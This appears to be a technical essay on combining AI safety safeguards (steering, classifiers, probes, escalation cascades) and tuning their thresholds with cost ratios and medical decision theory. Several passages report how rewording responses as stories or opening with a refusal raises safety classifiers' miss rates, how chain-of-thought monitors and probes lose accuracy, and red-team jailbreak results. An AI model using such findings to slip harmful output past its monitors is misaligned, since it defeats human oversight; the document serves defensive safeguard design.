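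A classifier trained under stricter rules might flag that last kind of answer, and a developer using the looser rules would record a false alarm even though the classifier had worked as trained. These differences matter more when steering produces many partial answers. Models can also write answers that only sound harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work in which such deceptive answers fooled safety classifiers.

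Style affects classifiers even when the harmful content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Rewriting the responses as stories raised the miss rate from 12% to 36% for a classifier from the HarmBench project, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell from 4% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. The larger changes are a reason for caution when a developer steers a model's personality or tone without changing the classifier.

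Duzan and Stickland (2026) did use real system prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, but they studied a monitor that read models' reasoning to look for bias, not harmful text. They found that prompts meant to keep models from being swayed by irrelevant details cut the monitor's detection of that influence from 16% to 5%, while the details kept changing the models' choices.

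### A different mix of remaining harms

Steering may prevent some kinds of harm better than others, which can change the mix of harmful responses that remain. If steering only removes some responses and leaves the others unchanged, this is correlation, and phi already accounts for it. The effect is interaction when steering turns one kind of harm into another, for instance when a model that would have given dangerous instructions insults the user instead.

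The mix also affects how much wording changes matter. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, opening the text with a refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. They suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with prose than with code.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested steering and an output filter separately and together on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The steering pushed the model's activations away from predicted toxicity. The filter took up to four samples and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored as safe, or the least toxic if none passed. For each toxic prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and checked whether an automatic toxicity score flagged any of them.

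| Safeguards | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Implied rate per continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7.8% |
| Steering | 76% | 5.5% |
| Filter | 31% | 1.5% |
| Both | 23% | 1.0% |

The last column gives rough estimates because it assumes that the 25 continuations are independent, while continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. By these estimates, steering alone leaves 71% of the toxic continuations and the filter alone leaves 19%. Together they leave 13%, which is what multiplying the two figures predicts, so there is no sign here that steering made the filter worse.

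The automatic score also became less reliable as detoxification became stronger, until human raters found most of the text it confidently marked as toxic to be harmless. Some of this would happen just because toxic text became rarer, even if the text were otherwise unchanged, but the flagged text also had an unusual mix of topics. In one version of the model, 30.2% of the flagged continuations contained the word "gay". That version was less toxic because of heavily filtered training data rather than steering, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

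### Probes that read steered activations

For a probe, steering can alter the evidence even if the model's words stay the same. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b. If steering adds λr at the layer where the probe reads, the score becomes

w·(h + λr) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·r)

The final term is the effect of steering. If it is positive, every steered response scores as more harmful, so at a fixed threshold the probe misses fewer harmful responses and raises more false alarms. If it is negative, the opposite happens. If w and r are orthogonal (w·r = 0), steering has no direct effect on the score. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports this orthogonality for the response probe and refusal vector in its combined defence.

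Always-on steering directly adds the same amount to every score, and this doesn't change how the responses rank. Conditional steering changes only some scores, so it can change the ranking.

The effect is harder to predict at later layers, because the model has processed the change by then. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering at several layers lasted to the output. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes distinguished steered activations from unsteered ones more accurately as the steering became stronger. That experiment did not measure how many more harmful responses a safety probe would miss.

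A large enough change can destroy a probe's ability to rank responses. *SteeringFrames* (2026) used a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After a trained change to the input pushed the model towards compliance, the AUROC fell to 0.55. Safety steering pushes the other way, but developers also steer models for other reasons. *Steering Externalities* (2026) warns that such steering can shift the activations for harmful requests towards those typical of harmless ones.

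Some systems deliberately put a probe after steering. *ARGUS* (2025) defends models that handle images and text against instructions hidden in their input. It steers the middle layers, then uses a probe to check whether the activations still indicate that the model is following the hidden instruction. If so, ARGUS replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. A probe in this position needs error rates measured with steering on, because steering might push the activations across the probe's boundary without changing what the model writes.

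### Seven safeguards tested separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, first individually and then as a pipeline that stops a request if any safeguard stops it. Two filters examined the wording of the prompt, two probes read the model's activations, and a guard model checked both prompts and responses. The other two safeguards altered generation. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, which is a form of steering. The other ran the model on several altered copies of the prompt and returned an answer from the majority.

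They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by request | Can the same harmful requests get past each safeguard if attackers adapt to each one separately? |
| Shared failure by prompt | Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt? |
| Leak rate of the whole pipeline | How often do attackers succeed against all the safeguards at once? |

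The joint-miss formula requires the second quantity. The first can't replace it, because wording that defeats one safeguard may fail against another. Neither determines the third, because a safeguard that alters generation changes the text that later safeguards receive, and attackers can adapt to the whole pipeline.

For the first quantity, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation when they repeated the same test on the model with no safeguards, where phi between runs averaged 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.03, while the three values behind it differed by up to 0.09. Harmful answers were easier to get for some requests than for others, and adjusting for this lowered the average phi for the pairs from 0.59 to 0.17. The test therefore couldn't trace the safeguards' shared failures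 to the way they work, but this doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

For the second quantity, they gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. Four of the seven let the model's own answer through at least 96% of the time. Two of these never blocked anything, so their phi was exactly 1. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the two share a flaw. Testing the unprotected model on the same prompts shows that neither did anything.

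For the third quantity, the six safeguards other than the guard model leaked 57% of harmful requests when combined, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. When the six were tested separately, 47% of requests got past every one of them, so combining them achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Multiplying the six separate leak rates would have given an estimate of 14%.

Chance explains at least part of the gap between 47% and 57%, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interaction. The two wording filters block almost nothing and don't alter the model's answers, yet 72% of requests leaked with both in place, against a predicted 65%. The unprotected model leaked about 74% of requests in each run, though not always the same ones. The phi between runs was 0.62, so only about 67% of requests would leak in both of two runs, even with no safeguards. Requiring a leak in six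 separate runs lowers the prediction further.

The refusals of harmless requests are clearer evidence of interaction, because the harmless prompts were the same in every test. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. The full pipeline refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Overlap between the separate refusals can't explain those 23. Without the guard model, the figures were 56 and 82, so the guard can't be the main cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the two safeguards that alter generation, which may together cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the refusal rate expected from the separate tests was 90%, and the pipeline's actual rate was 99.5%.

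The predictions for leaks and refusals were both too low. The estimates in the running example could be too low as well. If steered answers tripled the classifier's false-alarm rate to 0.3%, the service would have about 7,977 needless losses, well above the earlier upper limit of 5,994.

These measurements come from small models released in 2023 and may not carry over to current ones. In a repeat on Llama 2 7B, the leak rate for the six safeguards was again higher than predicted from the separate tests, at 6.3% compared with 1.3%. The repeat couldn't confirm the result for refusals, because that model already refused half of the harmless requests by itself and the full pipeline refused all of them. The leak rate also depended on the kind of attack. On Vicuna, the guard model alone leaked 3% of harmful requests under one kind and 19% under another.

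The study doesn't isolate the effect of steering on an output classifier, because none of its safeguards used activation steering and its guard model checked prompts as well as responses. The full pipeline, including the guard, leaked 2.3%, against a prediction of 1.7%. The guard alone leaked 3.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### When interaction helps the classifier

Steering can also make harmful text easier to catch. When Zhou and colleagues added a moralising passage to the end of 300 harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 of the 23 it had originally missed and still flagged all the others, so its miss rate fell from 7.7% to 2.3%. Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting responses as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four of their classifiers.

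If steering had the same effect on the harmful answers it failed to prevent, the running example would have about 6 leaks instead of 20. The effect depends on the wording and the classifier, since Llama Guard 4 missed more harmful replies when they opened with a refusal. A developer could also try to reduce the classifier's misses on the steered model's harmful answers by training it on examples of them. These would include refusals followed by harmful content, which WildGuard's training data lacked.

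## Choosing steering strength and classifier thresholds together

Steering strength works much like a classifier's threshold because stronger steering prevents more harmful answers but spoils more harmless ones. A developer who uses both has two controls that trade misses against false alarms, and the best setting for each depends on the other.

### What more strength buys

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured how both errors change with steering strength. They tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. The table shows the results for a refusal direction based on safety refusals.

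| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (by design) | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

Nearly all the benefit comes at the lowest strength, 10. Raising the strength to 30 stops two more harmful prompts but also stops 34 more harmless ones, and raising it again to 60 stops three more harmful prompts and 40 more harmless ones. The drop in false refusals at strength 10 may not be real, because when the researchers ran Llama 3 8B with the strength at zero, it refused only 26% of the harmless prompts, although the design called for 50%.

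Joad and colleagues repeated the test with ten other directions, taken from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech or of incomplete questions. All ten produced a broadly similar trade-off, although some needed stronger steering. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to avoid this trade-off. It uses a matrix that pushes malicious prompts towards refusal and barely changes harmless ones. To build it, they collect activations from many harmless prompts and look for directions in which those activations have almost no component. A projection keeps only the part of a prompt's activations that lies along these directions. They then use regularised least squares to fit a second matrix that maps what remains of a malicious prompt's activations to the refusal direction.

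Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the second was zero for every harmless prompt. The projection would discard the first number, so a harmless prompt at (3, 0) would get no push at any steering strength, while a malicious prompt at (3, 2) would get a push based on the 2. Real activations have few directions where every harmless prompt is at zero, so AlphaSteer treats the directions where harmless prompts are closest to zero as if they were zero, and harmless prompts still get a small push.

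In the table below, the first figure is the average percentage of jailbreaks stopped across seven kinds of jailbreak. The second is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from the XSTest test set that were answered.

| Model | No steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 92.4 | 100 / 4.0 | 91.9 / 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 97.2 | 100 / 71.6 | 97.3 / 95.6 |
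| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 82.0 | 99.4 / 6.0 | 98.2 / 79.2 |

By these figures, extra strength has almost no downside. The independent test by Canesse and colleagues was less favourable. With AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbours. On Llama 8B, the share of harmless neighbours answered fell from 97.1% to 73.8%. Gemma 4B lost few harmless answers but refused only 65.8% of harmful prompts. MMLU scores fell by 2.5 to 10.3 points across the four models.

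Most of the loss on Llama came from harmless prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure rather than its vocabulary. The harmless prompts used to build the matrix may have included too few of these. AlphaSteer appears to reduce the loss caused by stronger steering, but developers have to measure the reduction for each model.

### Three classifier settings

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the trade-offs a classifier offers by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Suppose the invented classifier has three settings on its curve, including the "standard" one used so far. The last two columns list leaks first and needless losses second, assuming independent errors.

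| Setting | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.03% | 200 / 300 | 40 / 5,293 |
| Standard | 90% | 0.1% | 100 / 999 | 20 / 5,989 |
| Strict | 95% | 0.5% | 50 / 4,995 | 10 / 9,965 |

To choose between them, the developer needs to decide how many needless losses one leak is worth. If it is worth 100, the weighted total is the needless losses plus 100 times the leaks. Without steering, the totals are 20,300 for lenient, 10,999 for standard and 9,995 for strict, so strict is best. With steering, they are 9,293, 7,989 and 10,965 in the same order, so standard is best.

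The extra losses per leak avoided give the cost ratios at which the best setting changes. Without steering, moving from lenient to standard avoids 100 leaks and adds 699 losses, or about 7 per leak. Moving from standard to strict avoids 50 leaks and adds 3,996 losses, or about 80 per leak. With steering, the same moves add about 35 and 400 losses per leak avoided.

| Best setting | Cost ratio without steering | Cost ratio with steering |
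|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Below 7 | Below 35 |
| Standard | 7 to 80 | 35 to 400 |
| Strict | Above 80 | Above 400 |

Steering prevents four-fifths of the harmful responses that a stricter classifier could have caught, but hardly any of the harmless ones it could wrongly flag. Making the classifier stricter therefore adds about five times as many false alarms for each extra harmful response it catches. If steering and the classifier make independent errors, the classifier should be less strict when steering works better.

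*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* also gives the base rates at which the best threshold changes. At a cost ratio of 100, the strict threshold is best if more than about 0.08% of the responses that reach the classifier are harmful, and the lenient one is best below about 0.007%. Steering lowers the invented service's rate from 0.1% to 0.02%, so the strict threshold is no longer best.

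The best setting can also differ between kinds of harm. At OpenAI's production rates, the best setting would be strict for sexual content (0.11%) and lenient for self-harm (0.0037%) if both kinds of leak had the same cost ratio. A developer who judged a self-harm leak ten times worse would choose standard for self-harm.

If the threshold can move continuously, the best point on the ROC curve is where its slope equals

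(1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × cost ratio)

*Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses an equivalent formula to choose cut-offs for liver stiffness, a sign of scarring. For the invented service, the minimum slope that justifies a stricter threshold is about 10 without steering and 50 with it. Moving from the standard to the strict threshold raises sensitivity by 5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.4, a slope of 12.5, so the move is worthwhile without steering but not with it.

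Many researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This picks the strict threshold whether steering is on or off. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the index implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate. For the invented service, that ratio would be 999 without steering and 4,999 with it. A developer who relied on the index would unintentionally treat a leak as five times worse after turning steering on.

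### The surface that two controls produce

With two thresholds, the possible results form a surface rather than a curve. Thompson describes this for repeated prostate cancer tests. Doctors usually apply the same threshold at every visit, which restricts them to one slice of the surface. Letting the threshold at later visits depend on the patient would give another slice.

A developer who fixes the steering strength and adjusts only the classifier also leaves some combinations untested. Suppose the invented steering method has two strengths besides the one used so far, which the table calls "medium". Weak steering fails on 50% of harmful responses and spoils 0.3% of harmless ones, while strong steering fails on 10% and spoils 2%. The table gives the total cost of each combination at a cost ratio of 100.

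| Steering | Lenient classifier | Standard classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20,300 | 10,999 | 9,995 |
| Weak | 13,296 | 8,993 | 10,477 |
| Medium | 9,293 | 7,989 | 10,965 |
| Strong | 22,274 | 21,959 | 25,375 |

Some combinations are not worth choosing at any cost ratio. Strong steering with the standard classifier has 10 leaks and 20,959 needless losses, while medium steering with the strict classifier has the same 10 leaks and only 9,965 needless losses.

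Medium steering with the standard classifier has the lowest total, 7,989, but a developer who tunes one control at a time may never find it. With steering off, the best classifier setting is strict, which gives a total of 9,995. With the classifier on strict, every strength of steering raises the total, so the developer leaves steering off. To reach the lower total, the developer has to change both controls together. A company could easily miss it if separate teams tune steering and the classifier.

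Choosing the strength to meet a fixed target can also go wrong. Joad and colleagues describe looking for the lowest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts, with a limit on false refusals. That may suit an experiment on steering alone. In the invented service, a 90% target would lead to strong steering and a total more than twice the lowest one, unless the limit on false refusals ruled out that strength.

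It is safer to search across all combinations of steering strength and classifier threshold. Fanshawe and colleagues note that a computer can search for the thresholds that achieve a chosen overall performance, provided the developer knows each test's accuracy and the later test's accuracy given the earlier result. For steering and a classifier, this means measuring how often the classifier misses the unwanted outputs that remain at each steering strength.

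### The equal-price condition

At the best combination, each control should buy its last avoided leak at the same price in needless losses. To see why, let H be the number of harmful responses without safeguards and N the number of harmless ones. Steering has failure rate f and spoil rate g, the classifier has miss rate m and false-alarm rate a, and k is the cost ratio. With independent errors,

total cost = k × H × f × m + N × [1 − (1 − g)(1 − a)]

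Lowering the classifier's threshold slightly reduces m by Δm and raises a by Δa. This avoids H × f × Δm leaks and adds N × (1 − g) × Δa needless losses. Strengthening steering slightly reduces f by Δf and raises g by Δg, which avoids H × m × Δf leaks and adds N × (1 − a) × Δg losses. Dividing losses by leaks gives the price of each change:

classifier's price = N(1 − g)Δa ÷ (H × f × Δm)

steering's price = N(1 − a)Δg ÷ (H × m × Δf)

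Strengthening either control slightly is worthwhile if it adds fewer than k needless losses per leak prevented. If one control adds more needless losses per leak prevented than the other, the developer can weaken the first and strengthen the second, keeping the same number of leaks with fewer needless losses. Adjustments keep helping until both controls add exactly k needless losses per leak prevented.

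With a few fixed settings, steering and the classifier can't match exactly on losses per leak prevented, but for each one the cost ratio k should fall between the figure for the last step taken and the figure for the next. In the table's best combination, the classifier's last step added 35 losses per leak prevented, and its next would add 398. Steering's last step added 67, and its next would add about 1,500. A cost ratio of 100 lies between the two figures in each pair.

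The steering failure rate f appears in the denominator of the classifier's price, so better steering raises the price of classifier strictness. Likewise, a better classifier lowers m, which raises the price of steering strength. This is why the developer in the earlier example got stuck. A strict classifier leaves so few leaks that the price of steering looks too high, and with steering off, the price of a strict classifier looks low. No small change can improve a combination that meets the equal-price condition, and more than one combination may meet it.

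### How shared errors weaken the rule

Without steering, the strict setting catches 50 harmful responses that the standard setting misses. If steering and the classifier fail independently, steering prevents 40 of those 50, leaving 10 for the strict setting to catch. If steering also tends to fail on the responses the standard setting misses, more than 10 remain and the strict setting is more useful.

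| How many of the 50 steering fails to prevent | Losses per leak avoided by moving to strict |
|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | About 400 |
| 18 (phi of 0.25 at both settings) | About 220 |
| 40 | About 100 |
| 50 (complete overlap) | About 80 |

With complete overlap, relaxing the classifier adds as many misses as it would without steering. At a cost ratio of 100, the strict setting becomes the best again once steering fails on at least 40 of the 50. Before relaxing a classifier, a developer should check how well steering works on the borderline cases that the relaxed setting would let through, because steering's average failure rate could be misleading.

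The table assumes that steering leaves these harmful answers unchanged. If steering rewords them so that the classifier detects fewer, the ROC curve changes, and the developer has to measure a new one with steering on.

### A token filter with a limit on needless interventions

Most steering methods offer no way to calculate in advance how many harmless answers a given strength will affect. Value-filtered decoding, the token filter that Einbinder and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does have a mathematical limit. The filter rejects any token that would take V, the unsteered model's probability of finishing the answer safely, below a cutoff c. A needless intervention occurs when V would have dipped below c during an answer that was going to end safely. The share of safe answers affected is at most

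c ÷ (1 − c) × E[(1 − p) ÷ p]

Here p is the probability that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely, and E is the average over the prompts that produced safe answers. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.95 for every prompt, the limit is 0.111 × 0.0526, or about 0.6%.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, a result about random processes, but the limit also follows from simple counting. Of the answers whose V falls below 0.1, fewer than one in ten would have ended safely, by the definition of V. The filter therefore intervenes needlessly at most once for every nine harmful answers that trigger it. The invented service has 1,000 harmful responses, so a cutoff of 0.1 would affect at most 111 safe ones.

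The cutoff is thus a kind of price, and the developer can derive it from the cost ratio. Suppose every intervention turns a harmful answer into a safe one or ruins an answer that was already safe. Intervening is then worthwhile when

V ÷ (1 − V) < k × m

With k = 100 and no classifier, m is 1 and the cutoff should be 0.99. With the standard classifier, m is 0.1 and the cutoff should be about 0.91, because the classifier would catch most of the harm. Many interventions only change the wording of a safe answer, which would justify a higher cutoff in both cases.

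The limit holds only if V is exact, and in practice a small neural network estimates it from the model's activations. The filter checks the estimate at every token, so even rare errors add up. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false dip below the cutoff, 26% of safe 300-token answers would have at least one.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the cutoff in a separate calibration step. They run the estimator over safe answers that the unsteered model wrote to similar prompts. They then choose a cutoff below the lowest estimate in most of these answers, so that it affects no more than a target share of them. In their experiments, the actual share of safe answers affected closely followed the target.

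The calibrated limit applies only if the service's prompts resemble those in the calibration set, and it doesn't cap how much harm gets through. The targets in the main comparisons were high, from 5% to 85%. When the researchers added random noise to the estimates, the filter kept most of its benefit. With noise twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, the share of harmless answers on one dataset fell from 93.5% to 87.5%, compared with 76% without a filter. Noise should also make the filter alter more safe answers, which the share of harmless answers doesn't measure.

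The filter can also let a low-value token into an answer. It draws a fixed number of candidate tokens at each step, and if all of them fall below the cutoff, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

### Escalation inside the classifier stage

A classifier stage can have two thresholds. In Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues developed this design in steps. The table compares four systems and gives their compute relative to the oldest. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

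| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

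The final system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. It escalated 5.5% of all exchanges and ultimately flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges pass. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses only some extra computing time, and the developer can set the probe's threshold low.

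The second classifier can't correct the probe's misses, because it never sees those exchanges. If the probe escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flags 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. Fanshawe and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where a first test with poor sensitivity keeps patients from reaching a better one. In this respect, escalation resembles the confirmation rule, even though the pipeline around it follows the either-stage rule. For the earlier two-classifier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from their own red-teaming, in which people hired to test the system attacked it.

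In the two-classifier version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute removes almost all of that 77%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% nearly halves the rest, leaving about an eighth of the original compute.

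The final system uses about 40 times less compute than running one large classifier on everything. Escalation accounts for only part of this saving, because a newer, more efficient large classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three before any traffic was diverted from it. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

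Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the cheaper final system isn't much easier to break than the two-classifier version, but weaker evidence that it's harder to break. If red-teamers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the two-classifier version, their 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

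### Combining two scores

When two detectors have read the same exchange, combining their scores usually works better than comparing each score with its own threshold. For any false-alarm rate, flagging the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible sensitivity. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given pair of scores occurs among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. If the two scores are independent within each of these groups, the combined ratio is the product of the separate ratios.

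The cutoff for the ratio equals the best slope on the ROC curve. At a cost ratio of 100, the invented service should flag an exchange if its ratio exceeds about 10 without steering, or 50 with it. Suppose a probe's score has a ratio of 8 and a guard model's score has a ratio of 9. Neither is high enough to justify a flag alone, but their product is 72, which is high enough even with steering. In another exchange, the probe's ratio might be 200 and the guard's 1 in 50. Their product is only 4, so the exchange should pass, although it would be blocked if a flag from either detector were enough.

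Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence if the scores are correlated. If the guard's score duplicated the probe's and each gave a ratio of 8, the combined ratio would be 8, not 64. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* combines the results of two medical tests into a single risk score and measures that score's ROC curve. A developer can do the same with labelled exchanges, without assuming that the scores are independent.

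Cunningham and colleagues average the two detectors' logits, the logarithms of the odds of harm that each detector assigns. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying odds, so if the logits are accurate and independent, an equal average ranks exchanges in the same order as the product of the likelihood ratios. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, equal weights were close to the best. The deployed system weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

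Averaging the scores of the probe and a small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of two separate classifiers, even though the second pair took more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new exchanges, though this should be true of every pair.

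### Why thresholds drift

A threshold chosen on one collection of harmless text can produce a different false-alarm rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the two oldest systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the system with separate classifiers refused 0.073%, nearly twice the 0.038% refused by the single classifier.

Differences in subject matter between the calibration text and real traffic are one likely cause of a change in the false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier falsely flags 5% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.05% of everything else. If chemistry makes up 1% of the calibration text, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%. With the same threshold, a student service where chemistry makes up 5% of traffic would have a rate of about 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than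 the separate classifiers did. Replacing one detector with another could therefore change the rate for such a service, even if both thresholds had been set to give a 0.1% rate on WildChat.

Drift also changes which setting is best. Suppose the invented classifier's false-alarm rates on real traffic were half those measured in calibration. With steering on, moving from standard to strict would then cause about 200 needless losses per leak avoided instead of 400. A developer who considers one leak as bad as 300 needless losses would choose standard based on the calibration rates, when strict would be better. The false-alarm rates used in this calculation should therefore be measured on the service's own traffic, with steering at the planned strength.

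## When another stage is worth its cost

In the invented service, adding the classifier to steering prevents 180 leaks and causes about 994 needless losses, while adding steering to the classifier prevents 80 leaks and causes about 4,990. The final pipeline is the same either way, but a developer could reasonably accept the first addition and reject the second.

### The break-even rule

A new stage is worth adding if

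leaks avoided × cost ratio > added needless losses + running cost

The cost ratio is the number of needless losses that count as much as one leak, so the running cost has to be in needless losses too. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of leaks avoided gives the break-even cost ratio, and the stage is worth adding at any higher ratio. The table leaves out running costs.

| Stage added | Errors on harmful cases | Leaks avoided | Added needless losses | Break-even cost ratio | Break-even at a tenth of the base rate |
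|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, to steering | Independent | 180 | 994 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Classifier, to steering | Phi of 0.5 | 120 | 994 | 8.3 | 83 |
| Steering, to classifier | Independent | 80 | 4,990 | 62 | 620 |
| Steering, to classifier | Phi of 0.5 | 20 | 4,990 | 250 | 2,500 |

When steering and the classifier tend to miss the same harmful responses, the case for adding steering weakens far more than the case for adding the classifier. If their misses have a phi correlation of 0.5, the classifier catches 120 of the 200 harmful responses that get past steering, while steering prevents only 20 of the 100 that get past the classifier.

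If the base rate is ten times lower, each stage prevents a tenth as many leaks but spoils almost as many harmless requests, so every break-even figure rises tenfold. This holds even when running costs are included, because the service still has to steer or check every response. At a cost ratio of 100, a developer with the lower base rate should keep the classifier and drop the steering.

Suppose the developer spends $360 to run the classifier on a million responses and would pay $1 to spare a user one needless loss. The running cost then equals 360 needless losses, and including it raises the break-even ratio for adding the classifier to steering from 5.5 to 7.5. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, account for the running cost without using money. They ask how many tests a doctor would run, at most, to find one true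 case if the test were perfect. If the most is 30 scans, each scan counts as a thirtieth of a found case. Similarly, a developer willing to run a perfect classifier on at most 500,000 responses per leak prevented would set the running cost at two leaks per million responses, or 200 needless losses at a cost ratio of 100.

The leaks avoided should include only those the new stage itself prevents. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a guard that reads both images and text. It blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests sent to one model, but that model alone would have complied with only 3% to 6% of them. Another model complied with 60% of the requests when they arrived as images, and the same guard cut successful attacks on it to 2%. The guard therefore prevented about ten times as many leaks with the second model.

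An added stage may prevent no leaks, as with the extra rule pack in Yang's tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that five of their seven safeguards didn't measurably lower the success rate of one attack. A stage that prevents no leaks isn't worth even one false alarm, whatever the cost ratio.

### Treatment thresholds and net benefit

The break-even rule is a version of one that doctors use to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the original model by Pauker and Kassirer. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at

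p = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

For a classifier, "treatment" means blocking the response, and B/H is the cost ratio. At a ratio of 100, a developer should block any response with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. The classifier breaks even when its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, equals the blocking threshold. With steering on, that share is 15.3%, so the break-even cost ratio is 5.5.

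Steering raises no flags, so it has no predictive value, but Djulbegovic and colleagues give a second formula for treatments that prevent an event. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk of the event exceeds a threshold equal to the harm of treatment, weighted by how much the patient minds it, divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. With the classifier already running, the risk of a leak is 0.01%. Steering spoils 0.5% of answers, and at a cost ratio of 100 that harm counts as 0.005%. If steering prevents 80% of the remaining leaks, the threshold is 0.00625%, so steering is worthwhile. If it prevents only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.025%, which is above the risk, and steering is no longer worthwhile.

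They also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the value. Suppose 1 in 100 harmful responses leads to an injury, and the developer considers an injury as bad as 10,000 needless losses. The cost ratio is then 10,000 per injury, or 100 per harmful response. A developer who used the base rate of injuries with the ratio of 100 would apply the 1 in 100 twice and undervalue every safeguard a hundredfold.

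Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For the invented classifier, at a cost ratio of 100 and a running cost of 360, the lower threshold is about 15 harmful responses per million and the upper one is about 9%. A tool that only converts recipes to metric units might fall below the lower threshold and need no classifier. Requests that match a known jailbreak might exceed the upper one, in which case the service should refuse them without running the classifier.

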